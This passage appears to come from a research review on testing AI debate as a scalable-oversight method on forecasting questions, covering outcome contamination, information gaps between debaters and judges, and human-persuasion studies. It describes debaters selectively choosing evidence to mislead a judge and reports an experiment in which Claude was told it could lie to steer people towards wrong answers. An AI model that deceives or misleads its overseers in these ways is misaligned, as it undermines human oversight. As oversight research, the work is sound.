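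**If only the debaters know the outcome**, this is a hidden-answer debate, like those about short stories the judge hasn't read. It is a valid test of debate, but it no longer tests how debate handles uncertainty. The ceiling on accuracy also disappears, because the ideal verdict is now certainty in the right answer rather than a probability such as 70%.

Such a test needs far fewer questions. Suppose judges start at 50% and always end at 80% for one side, which is the right side in four debates out of five. Their average score improves from 0.25 to 0.16, and about 56 questions are enough to detect the improvement. An experimenter who mistook this for a forecasting result would think debate had removed uncertainty that nobody could have removed at the time.

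**One debater can know the outcome** even when both are copies of the same model, if each runs its own searches and only one finds a leaked page. Suppose the judge starts at 50% for the right answer. When the informed debater argues for that answer, the judge ends at 80%, a lift of 0.21. When it argues for the wrong one, it knows what to play down, and the judge ends at 40% for the right answer, a lift of −0.11.

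On Polymarket, 73% of questions resolve NO. At that rate, the average lift is 0.12 if the informed debater always argues NO and −0.02 if it always argues YES. Assigning sides at random still gives an average lift of 0.05, so randomization doesn't remove the effect. Experimenters should give both debaters the same evidence, and should also swap the sides and compare the results.

When the debaters and the judge all know the outcome, the judge starts near the right answer and should stay there. At most, the experimenter learns whether a debater can talk a judge out of something the judge already knows. In many backtests, human judges who follow the news know the outcome, whether or not the debaters do.

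### Giving the debaters a later cutoff on purpose

An experimenter could deliberately use debaters with a later training cutoff than the judge, but no published experiment appears to have done this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues distinguish debates in which the debaters are more capable than the judge from debates in which they have information the judge lacks. The information gap is usually a text hidden from the judge, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). Carro and colleagues hid nothing from the judge and relied on the debaters being more capable.

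A test based on cutoffs could work like this:

1. Choose a judge with an early cutoff and a debater model with a later one. For example, GPT-5.1 (September 2024) could judge two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro (January 2025).
2. Collect questions that opened and resolved between the two dates.
3. Ask the debater model how each event turned out, and keep the questions it can answer in detail.
4. Give both debaters a file of documents from before the question opened, and turn off web search.
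5. Hold the debates and score the verdicts immediately.

At step 3, the experimenter shouldn't select questions that the judge gets wrong, because any debate that moved the judge towards 50% would then look helpful. Models may also be better at recalling that something happened than that it didn't, so the experimenter should check that the selected questions don't mostly resolve YES.

This design needs no waiting, and the judge really doesn't know the outcome. But the debaters could just announce it. Both would claim to remember the result, one of them falsely, and the judge couldn't check either claim. The experimenter could ban any mention of events after the question opened, but the debaters' knowledge would still affect which evidence they chose. A debater who knows that a central bank cut rates in June can search the file for the one official who hinted at a cut in March. The opponent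 also knows about the cut and can prepare to discredit that official. The test would show whether a judge can avoid being misled by debaters who select evidence knowing the outcome. That is useful to know, but it isn't the same as weighing evidence about a question whose outcome nobody knows yet.

The newer debaters will probably also be more capable than the judge, so the experimenter would have to separate the effect of ability from the effect of knowledge, for example by repeating the debates with the same models on similar questions that opened after both cutoffs. If the lift is 0.09 on the first set and 0.01 on the second, most of the first figure comes from knowing the outcomes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds a more general limitation, that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning ability intact. The experimenter would therefore learn little from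 the cutoff design about debaters that can out-reason the judge.

### Which safeguards remove the problem

| Safeguard | Removes | Only reduces | Doesn't address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped verdict from before the outcome exists | Memory, leaked pages, clues in the question | – | Copied forecasts |
| Questions opened after every model's release | Memory | Copied forecasts | Leaked pages, clues in the question |
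| Evidence file saved before the outcome, with no live search | Leaked pages | Copied forecasts | Memory, clues in the question |
| Asking each model for the outcome | – | Memory | Leaked pages, clues in the question, copied forecasts |
| Telling each model to forget | – | Memory | Leaked pages, clues in the question, copied forecasts |

**Time-stamped verdicts.** Holding the debate before the event is the only complete protection against contamination, because nobody can remember or look up an outcome that doesn't exist yet. A time stamp lets outsiders confirm that the verdict came before the event. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a version of the forecasting benchmark Foresight Arena uses a commit–reveal scheme, in which forecasters first publish a coded fingerprint of their forecast and reveal the forecast later, so they can't change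 it and others can't copy it. A time stamp doesn't help in a backtest, where the judge gives the verdict after the event.

**Questions opened after every cutoff.** A model's release date is a safer starting point for questions than its stated training cutoff, because a model can't have learned about later events if its weights haven't changed since release. The developer must also leave the system prompt unchanged, since an update could add recent news. Chandak and colleagues followed the release-date rule for Qwen3, released in April 2025, by testing it on events from May to August. Paleka and colleagues consider a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff prudent, but developers now release models so soon after their cutoffs that the two rules give similar dates.

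The earliest usable question date depends on the newest model in the debate, whether debater or judge, so an experimenter using a model released last week has almost no resolved questions to work with. Older models allow a longer backtest, but Lee and colleagues point out that newer models are more capable.

Chandak and colleagues replaced live search with monthly snapshots of news articles from the CommonCrawl archive, and used only articles from at least a month before the question's resolution date. Saved copies can't pick up later edits or new sidebars. But if someone who knows the outcome selects the documents, or a current search engine ranks them, the selection can still reveal the outcome. According to El Lahib and colleagues, FutureSearch's snapshot system had this weakness because it returned only saved pages but ranked them using live Google results. It is safest for the experimenter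 to assemble the documents on the day the question opens.

Experimenters who need live search can filter the results. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a second model flags search results that reveal later information. The developers then recalculate the Brier score twice, once without the questions that had flagged results and once with a forecast of 50% on each of them. This shows how much the score depends on the leaks the second model caught, but not how much it depends on those it missed.

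**Asking for the outcome.** Before a debate, an experimenter can ask each model what happened, without giving it any documents. *FutureBench* (2026) uses this kind of probe to find out what each model can answer, instead of relying on dates alone. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a model's real cutoff by asking about dated events and finding where its answers get worse.

A correct answer may be a guess, especially to a yes-or-no question. A model that refuses to answer may still know the outcome, as GPT-4o's denials suggest. The models in *LLMLagBench* declined 13% to 99% of questions about events after their estimated cutoffs, so their willingness to answer depends heavily on how developers trained them. Questions about details that are hard to guess, such as the date of a vote and the number of votes on each side, are a better test.

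Discarding every question that a model answers correctly creates a new bias. Suppose 100 events each have an 80% chance of happening, and a model with no knowledge of the outcomes reasonably answers YES to all of them. The experimenter discards the roughly 80 questions it got right and keeps about 20, all of which resolved NO. On those, the well-calibrated forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.64, while a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 (lower is better), so a debate that only made judges less confident would appear to greatly improve their forecasts.

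A backtest could show a large advantage for debate over consultancy that would vanish on questions nobody can answer yet, even if both methods are tested on the same contaminated questions. If the AI advisers know the outcome, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer can hide what it knows, while a debater arguing for the wrong answer faces an opponent who also knows the outcome. Experimenters can still use backtests to find confusing instructions and debates that run too long, and then measure debate's advantage on unresolved questions.

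## What debaters know that the judge does not

Nobody in the debate knows the outcome of an unresolved question, so the debaters can help the judge only by supplying other information or reasoning that the judge lacks, such as a document the judge hasn't read, a precedent, a calculation, or the flaw in an argument the judge finds convincing. If the debaters have the same evidence as the judge and reason no better, the judge could have written the transcript alone, and the debate provides at most extra time to think.

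Evidence is the easiest of these to control, because an experimenter can give the debaters a document and keep it from the judge. Researchers call this information asymmetry. Debate has worked most reliably with it, and results without it are mixed.

### Hidden articles and visible problems

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debates with and without information hidden from the judge, using nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters could read and quote an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included maths, logic and science questions, everyone had the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

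When the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, answered more accurately after a debate than alone. On text questions with nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 improved significantly (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters could tell it little that it didn't already know. More capable debaters made the judge more accurate when an article was hidden, but made less difference otherwise.

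All the judges did best when they read the article and saw no debate. A forecasting experiment with hidden documents therefore needs an extra group of judges who read the documents and see no debate. If that group forecasts better than the judges who see the debate, debate is a poor way to convey the information in the documents, although it could still be useful when there is too much material for the judge to read.

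Elasky and colleagues hid no information from the judge in their experiments with a proposer and a critic. Debate still helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Judge checked the work in consultancy | Judge checked the work in debate |
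|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only correct verdicts. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt.

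On the three pairs where debate helped, the judges ended up within three points of the critic's own score and accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. On the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to it. Both conditions failed on the same two pairs, so these results can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues treat the rule as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs, and they warn that it doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides.

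Every debater in the experiment was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairs where debate failed, so that ability is not enough for debate to work. The useful comparison is between the debater and the judge.

A judge can test a criticism of some code by working through an example, but a judge with no sources can't check a forecasting debater's claim that unemployment has fallen three months in a row. To meet the second condition, the experimenter would have to let the judge look up such claims, or at least verify quotations, as Kenton and colleagues did with the hidden articles.

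### When discussion adds nothing on average

A theorem from the other kind of "debate", in which several models discuss a question and then vote, shows what happens when the participants have nothing new to tell each other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model such a discussion like this:

1. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight.
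2. Each agent gives one answer at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs.
3. Each agent looks at the answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 in each round.

Suppose an agent has a weight of *a* on the right answer out of a total weight of *A*, so its belief in the right answer is *p* = *a*/*A*. It then sees *m* answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer is also *p*. About *mp* of those answers will be right, so

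expected new belief = (*a* + *mp*) / (*A* + *m*) = *p*

For example, an agent with weights of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one has a belief of 60%. If it sees five answers and all are right, its belief rises to 11/15, or 73%. If none are right, it falls to 6/15, or 40%. On average three are right, so its expected belief is 9/15, which is still 60%.

Discussion leads some agents towards the right answer and others away from it, but expected correctness doesn't rise from one round to the next. Correctness is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for the collective belief of a group whose members start with different beliefs.

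Their experiments broadly support this. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from seven benchmarks, on which a single copy averaged 72.1%. A majority vote got 76.9% with no discussion, 73.8% after two rounds of discussion, and 70.5% after five. The model is small, but a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results on two of the benchmarks. One exception was medical questions, where agents playing different roles, such as a doctor and a psychologist, got 84.2% with discussion and 82.4% with a vote alone.

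The agents in the theorem only count answers and don't make arguments, so the theorem doesn't show that arguments are useless. A minority answer has the same influence whether the argument for it is excellent or bad. There is also no separate judge. The theorem is best read as describing discussion that carries no information about which answer is right.

Such a discussion worsens the expected score of forecasters who state probabilities. In the example above, the agent's belief stays at 60% on average but varies by about seven points either way, which raises its expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.165.

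A well-calibrated judge's forecasts are also a martingale, but in a different sense. Suppose a judge starts at 50% on every question, and debates move the judge to 80% on half the questions and to 20% on the rest. The average forecast of YES is still 50%, but if the new forecasts are accurate, the average probability that the judge gives to the actual outcome rises from 50% to 68%. An unchanged average forecast of YES is therefore no reason to think that the debates failed. In Choi and colleagues' model, by contrast, the probability of the right answer is what doesn't rise.

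### Schneider and Schramm's groups of three

Two studies have tested discussion between AI models on forecasting questions. In both, the models cooperate rather than defend assigned sides, and their own forecasts are combined without a separate judge. The results are therefore relevant to whether reading other models' reasons can improve a forecast, but they don't test AI debate.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament held in the second quarter of 2025. Three models forecast each question separately, then read one another's forecasts and reasons before forecasting again. The median of the three was the group's forecast. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model.

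The researchers also varied the information each model received. They had Gemini condense Metaculus users' comments on each question into three separate pieces, then gave each model either all three ("shared") or a different one ("distributed"). They scored the groups by log loss, the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group and information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value | Smallest detectable change |
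|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Different models, distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 | 0.047 |
| Copies, shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 | 0.038 |
| Copies, distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 | 0.061 |

The last column is the change that the study had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard deviation of the changes divided by √202. For different models with shared information, the standard deviation was 0.117, which gives 0.023. (Schneider and Schramm also mention 606 forecasts by groups of copies, but their test statistics match 202.)

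The one significant result is slightly smaller than the study could reliably detect. If the true improvement was 0.020, the study had about a two in three chance of finding it. Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests without adjusting for the number of tests, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The lack of improvement among copies is also weak evidence, because the study could easily have missed a benefit of 0.020 there.

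Discussion may also have helped by changing how the forecasts combine. The median of three separate forecasts ignores how far the other two are from it. During discussion, each model can move towards the others, which makes the result more like an average. Comparing discussion with a plain average of the first forecasts would show how much the reasons contributed.

Surprisingly, before any discussion, models with all three pieces of information did not forecast significantly better than models with none. The distributed groups therefore had little useful information to share, so the experiment can't show whether discussion spreads useful private information.

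Contamination raises a more serious doubt. Schneider and Schramm state, without giving dates, that all three models' training cutoffs came before the questions were published. This conflicts with the Polymarket study by Li, Li and Cong, which lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models with a cutoff after 30 June 2025. If Sonnet's training data included some outcomes, its arguments could have passed that information to GPT-5 and Gemini. Three copies of Sonnet would have gained nothing from discussion, since they all had the same training data. This would produce the pattern in the table, with gains for different models and none for copies.

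Groups of Sonnet copies had the best scores before discussion, at about 0.44, against 0.48 for GPT-5 and at least 0.63 for Gemini. But Sonnet may just have been a better forecaster, or it may have had easier questions, since the researchers divided the questions among the three models for this comparison. Repeating the study on questions that opened after all three models were released would settle the matter.

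### InfoDelphi's private documents

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, start from the martingale result. They argue that agents with identical evidence mostly reinforce one another, so a designer should deliberately give them different evidence. Their system, InfoDelphi, works like this:

1. Collect up to 30 documents on a question, cut each to 500 characters, and rank them by how well their words match the question.
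2. Give the most relevant half to all three agents. Deal out the rest, so that each agent also has documents the others can't see.
3. Have each agent make a forecast and write a rationale.
4. Show each agent the others' forecasts and rationales, and have it forecast again.
5. Combine the final forecasts, with more weight on those further from 50%.

The researchers justify the split with a formula for the correlation between two agents' errors:

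correlation = *s*²*V* / (*s*²*V* + (1 − *s*)²*W*)

Here *s* is the share of documents that everyone sees, *V* is the variance of errors from shared documents, and *W* is the variance of errors from private ones. If half the documents are shared and the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5. Averaging three forecasts then removes a third of the error variance, but it would remove none if the errors were perfectly correlated. The formula assumes that different agents' private documents lead to independent errors, which is doubtful when the documents are news reports about the same event.

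On 375 Polymarket questions, three copies of GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.178 with this system and were on the correct side of 50% for 77.9% of them. A single copy that read all the documents scored 0.216 and was on the correct side for 69.9%. If the questions resolved NO as often as Polymarket's do overall, always answering NO would be right 73.3% of the time, and a constant forecast of 26.7% would score 0.196.

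Li, Tao and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Brier score | Correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Documents assigned at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| Only 30% of documents shared | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| All documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Equal weight for every forecast | 0.196 | 74.9% |
| A third round of forecasts | 0.196 | 75.7% |
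| No discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Discussion with forecasts but no rationales | 0.211 | 70.4% |

The evidence for the researchers' conclusion that private documents are essential is weak. The full system's score of 0.178 looks like a lucky run, since it averaged 0.189 over three runs with the same model, with a standard deviation of 0.009. That average is almost the same as the score with random assignment and only 0.004 better than the score with everything shared.

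The evidence for exchanging reasons is better. Over three runs, GPT-5.4 mini's average score improved from 0.208 without discussion to 0.189 with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 0.184 to 0.163, while Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, barely improved, from 0.209 to 0.204. When the agents saw only one another's forecasts, they did slightly worse than with no discussion. These results are encouraging for debate, where the judge gets arguments rather than forecasts.

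### How close the evidence came to the outcome

InfoDelphi's documents could date from after a question opened, as long as they predated the market's resolution. One question was whether the price of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, would reach $4,600 between 29 September and 5 October, and the agents had price reports from 3 October. Another was whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 on 28 November, and the agents had reports that it had launched on 18 November.

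In the worst case, the evidence contained the outcome itself. On a question about whether investors would commit more than $1.8 billion to a token sale by the company MegaETH, one agent's rationale cited a Polymarket page showing that the market had already resolved No. The researchers chose markets that resolved after GPT-5.4 mini's training cutoff, but the documents could still reveal the outcome. At least some of the questions therefore tested whether the agents could find a known answer, much like the debates about hidden articles.

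In the MegaETH example, a single model that read all the documents gave YES a 95% chance, apparently because it gave more weight to many reports of heavy demand than to one precise figure of $1.39 billion. In the group, one agent dropped from 86% to 11% after the others cited that figure. A debater could likewise help a judge by pointing out a decisive fact in documents the judge also has.

On another question, discussion made a shared mistake worse. All three agents gave a 98% chance that Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, because their documents described strikes in June. After they read one another's rationales, their combined forecast rose to 99.6%. The market resolved No, probably because the June strikes didn't count under its rules. In a debate with assigned sides, the NO debater would have had a strong reason to ask whether those strikes counted, while none of the cooperating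 agents had a similar reason to question their shared answer.

### Whether models forecast better than judges

The natural equivalent of Elasky and colleagues' first condition in forecasting is that the debater's own forecasts should be more accurate than the judge's. Whether today's models meet this condition depends on who the judge is.

The best recent comparison of bots with skilled people comes from a tournament Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the bots' questions. They had three days per question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots, which it had picked using other questions. Because both teams faced the same questions, Good Judgment's objection to ForecastBench doesn't apply.

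The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from a 4.87-point lead for them to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A 1.25-point lead is roughly the difference between giving that outcome 70% and giving it 69.1%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, roughly the difference between 70% and 57%. The change is large, but it isn't an exact measure of the bots' progress because the question sets differ.

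Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, so this result doesn't show that a single AI debater is as good as a professional. The leading bots were also elaborate systems, often with several models and several kinds of search. The best of Metaculus's own simple bots, which ran GPT-5.1 with a fixed prompt and a news search, came 18th.

Few debate judges will be professional forecasters. A typical judge might be a member of the public with half an hour for each question. The Metaculus results make it likely that a strong model with access to news would forecast better than that person, though they don't test this comparison directly. If the judges were a team of professionals, the debaters might have no advantage in forecasting skill, and any benefit from the debate would have to come from facts or arguments the team had missed.

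When the judge is another model, the experimenter can estimate the gap from existing scores. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. If a Flash judge matched Gemini 3 Pro's score after watching copies of that model debate, the judge lift would be 0.045. With GPT-5 as the debater and GPT-5 Mini as the judge, the same calculation gives only 0.006. For events with a 60% chance, by the earlier sample-size formula, it would take roughly 170 questions to detect the first lift and 1,250 to detect the second.

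The experimenter should measure this gap directly by asking the debater model for its own forecast before assigning it a side. The judge's progress can then be expressed as

share of the gap closed = judge lift / (judge's first Brier score − debater's own Brier score)

If the judge scores 0.179 before the debates and 0.160 after them, and the debater's own forecasts score 0.134, the debates have closed 42% of the gap between judge and debater. A low share would mean that the debaters knew something useful and the judge didn't pick it up. If there was no gap before the debates, a failed debate is much weaker evidence about the protocol. The share can exceed 100%, because a judge who combines the debaters' evidence with their own may become more accurate than the debaters. The share is meaningful only with a reasonably large gap and many questions, since otherwise it is calculated by dividing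 by a small, noisy number.

### Ways to create a gap

An experimenter can give the debaters an advantage in three main ways. (Debaters with later training cutoffs are another possibility, but they may know the outcome.)

| Method | What the judge lacks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private documents | A fixed file of evidence | The experimenter controls the gap and can verify quotations | The judge could often just read the file |
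| Search for debaters only | Whatever the debaters find | Resembles how people would use an AI adviser | The gap varies by question, and may be small |
| Stronger debaters | Forecasting or reasoning skill | Closest to debate's purpose | The judge may not recognize the better argument |

**Private documents** create a useful gap between debaters and judge only if they improve forecasts, and they often don't. Schneider and Schramm's summaries made no significant difference. El Lahib and colleagues found that web pages free of later information barely improved a model's score. In Li, Tao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 mini scored better with no documents (0.201) than after reading all of them (0.216). The documents put its forecasts on the correct side of 50% slightly more often, so its score probably got worse because they made it overconfident. Before holding debates, an experimenter should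 check that the documents help a forecaster who reads them directly.

InfoDelphi's way of distributing documents would also be a mistake in a debate. Its agents cooperate, so each has a reason to share what it finds, but a debater for YES who alone holds the best evidence for NO has every reason to withhold it. If the experimenter assigned the documents at random, each decisive one would have a 50% chance of going to the debater it hurts, and the judge might never hear of it. Both debaters should have all the documents, so that each can point out what the other omits.

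**Search for debaters only** has a similar problem if each debater runs its own searches, so the experimenter should pool the results and save the pages. It is also unclear how much advantage search provides. Metaculus tested eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but had different search arrangements. The bot with the AskNews service scored higher than the one with no research, but their 95% intervals overlapped. Newer models may make better use of search results.

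Debaters can have an advantage over the judge without hidden evidence if they are more skilled, and that skill can come from more reasoning effort as well as from a different model. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at the high setting and 4.6 at the standard one. An experimenter could therefore use one model for both roles and give the debaters more reasoning, so that debaters and judge have the same training data.

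Stronger debaters are the best choice for the main test, because people want debate for cases where an AI system can out-think its overseer. A smaller set of debates with private documents would still be a valuable check on the setup. If the documents clearly help people who read them, but judges learn nothing from debaters who have them, the experimenter should fix the protocol or the judge's instructions before testing whether judges benefit from debaters' superior reasoning.

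## Experiments with advocates on unresolved questions

That main test needs two debaters on opposite sides, a separate judge, and questions that are still open. A limited search of the literature found no experiment with all three, although one may exist unpublished or under another name. In the closest experiments, people forecast with a single AI adviser that sometimes tried to mislead them. These results show roughly how far one advocate can move a forecaster, and a debate would have to do better than that.

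### One persuader at a time

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

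Each question had two possible answers, and a random draw for each question determined whether the persuader should steer the quiz taker towards the correct answer ("truthful" persuasion) or the wrong one ("deceptive" persuasion). The questions came from three sets of 18. One set was trivia, and another paired a real answer with a made-up one, such as whether the longest river in South America is the Amazon or the "Oiticica". The third set was forecasts. People answered these on 10 February 2025, and they resolved on 24 February. They included whether the S&P 500 would close higher than it had on 10 February, whether it would rain in Phoenix, and whether Mike Johnson would still be Speaker of the House.

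Nobody knew the correct answers to the forecasting questions, so the researchers gave persuaders the recent two-week trend instead. They counted persuasion as truthful if it matched the direction of the trend and deceptive if it went against it. But the instructions told Claude to treat whatever it considered most likely as the correct answer, which could differ from the trend. As a check, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify the direction of persuasion from the chats themselves, and the overall results barely changed. An experimenter can avoid the problem by telling each advocate whether to argue for YES or NO.

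Across all three sets, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues report most figures either for all questions or for all except the forecasts. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate for the forecasts alone, if they made up a third of each quiz.

| Persuader and direction | Quiz takers who chose the persuader's answer | Accuracy compared with working alone |
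|---|---|---|
| Claude, with the trend | about 78% | about +9 points |
| Human, with the trend | about 76% | about +7 points |
| Claude, against the trend | about 57% | about −7 points |
| Human, against the trend | about 50% | about −5 points |

These estimates could easily be off by several points, so the small differences between Claude and the human persuaders mean little. Whether the persuader argued for or against the trend had a much larger effect. About 78% of quiz takers chose the trend's answer when Claude argued for it, and about 43% when Claude argued against it. People were also easier to mislead about the future than about facts. Human persuaders succeeded in about half of their deceptive attempts on the forecasts, compared with 28% on the other two sets.

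This is effectively consultancy. Averaged over both directions, quiz takers with a human persuader got 70.2% of all questions right, the same as people working alone, while those with Claude got 68.8%. The gains and losses also roughly cancel on the forecasts. An adviser like this makes people's answers depend on which side it was assigned, without making them more accurate overall.

Claude wrote an average of 70 words of advice per question and human persuaders wrote 14, far less than either side writes in a typical AI debate. Claude's instructions also allowed it to "provide non-factual information and lie". A consultant that had to make true claims, or could write more, might produce quite different results.

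Quiz takers became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Its success rate started about 13 points above that of human persuaders and then fell by about a point per question. The fall came from its deceptive attempts. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same did not happen with human persuaders. Quiz takers could recognize Claude's deception because they knew some of the trivia. In a quiz made up only of forecasts, they would have fewer chances to do so and might trust Claude for longer.

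Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's advantage to its tone. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than people did, and this difference statistically accounts for about 1.5 points of its nearly eight-point advantage. They measured only how often the words appeared, so the words may be a proxy for some other feature of Claude's writing. If the explanation is right, an opponent could be particularly useful on forecasts, where such certainty is rarely justified and the opponent has a reason to point that out.

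### What eighteen outcomes can show

The 888 quiz takers made nearly 3,000 forecasts, but these covered only 18 outcomes, all decided over the same two weeks. Adding quiz takers, like adding judges to one debate, increases the number of forecasts but not the number of outcomes.

They do add information about persuasion. Measuring how often people chose the persuader's answer doesn't require knowing what happened, and hundreds of people answered in each condition, so the finding that one-sided advocacy moved people's forecasts on these questions is fairly solid. It is less clear how well the finding would apply to other questions, because 18 questions is a small sample. Some were also close to settled in advance, such as whether the US national debt would be lower two weeks later.

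The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The trend pointed to the right answer on 14 of the 18 questions and to the wrong answer on four. Suppose a persuader raises the share of people choosing the trend's answer by *s* points on every question. Accuracy then rises by *s* on 14 questions and falls by *s* on four, so

average change in accuracy = (14*s* − 4*s*) / 18 ≈ 0.56*s*

If the trend had held on only nine of the 18 questions, the same persuasion would have had no average effect on accuracy. It held on 14, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 91%, and the multiplier in the formula anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The experiment can't show how much a "truthful" adviser would improve people's forecasts on new questions, or how much a "deceptive" one would worsen them.

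Liu and colleagues also ran a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, but they replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, so it doesn't add any forecast outcomes.

### Good and bad assistants in 2023

Three of the same researchers, Philipp Schoenegger, Peter Park and Ezra Karger, had earlier tested AI assistants that didn't argue for an assigned answer. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked people on 21 November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea and the dollar's value in roubles. Their analysis covers 991 people in three groups:

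- One group used GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to follow the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from base rates.
- Another used GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates.
- The control group used an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all.

The researchers measured error as the distance between the forecast and the true value, scaled to make the six questions comparable. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the bad one. Error was clearly lower with either assistant than in the control group, and the difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant.

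A question about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power, distorted the comparison. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, while the bad assistant suggested much larger numbers that were nearer the truth. Without that question, the average errors were 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the bad one, and the good assistant's lead over the bad one became significant (p = 0.024). Schoenegger and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned analysis.

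Surprisingly, even the deliberately bad assistant made individuals more accurate on average. When the researchers asked it directly for the number of migrants, its answer was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant. The most likely explanation for the improvement is that people who could type any number sometimes made wild guesses, and even a poor assistant kept them to a sensible order of magnitude. The group medians, which wild guesses barely affect, support this. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the median forecast was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. The bad assistant probably increased the median's error because it pulled everyone in the same direction.

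Yes-or-no questions don't allow guesses that are wrong by a factor of a thousand, so most of the bad assistant's benefit would probably disappear in a test of debate, but it would still pull people's forecasts in the same direction. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't compare either assistant with having none. There were also only six outcomes, regardless of how many people took part. The study is best read as an early sign that people absorb an adviser's biases along with its knowledge, and the model it used is now outdated.

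### Two sides without a debate

Some forecasting systems consider both sides of a question without holding a debate. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a "devil's advocate" prompt under which a model makes the strongest case for a high probability, then attacks every argument it has just made and argues for a low one. A single model argues both sides, so no opponent gains by finding flaws that the model passes over. A similar prompt from Pratt and colleagues made PaLM 2's forecasts worse. Schneider and Schramm's groups and InfoDelphi each had several participants, but they cooperated.

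Another prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* would be more useful for preparing a debate. It asks a model to imagine a room of superforecasters and list the factual questions their disagreement depends on, each with two contradictory premises. An experimenter could give this list to both debaters before they start. If both then argue about the same question, such as whether party leaders have the votes, the judge can follow the dispute more easily than if one talks about precedent and the other about polls.

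### The missing experiment

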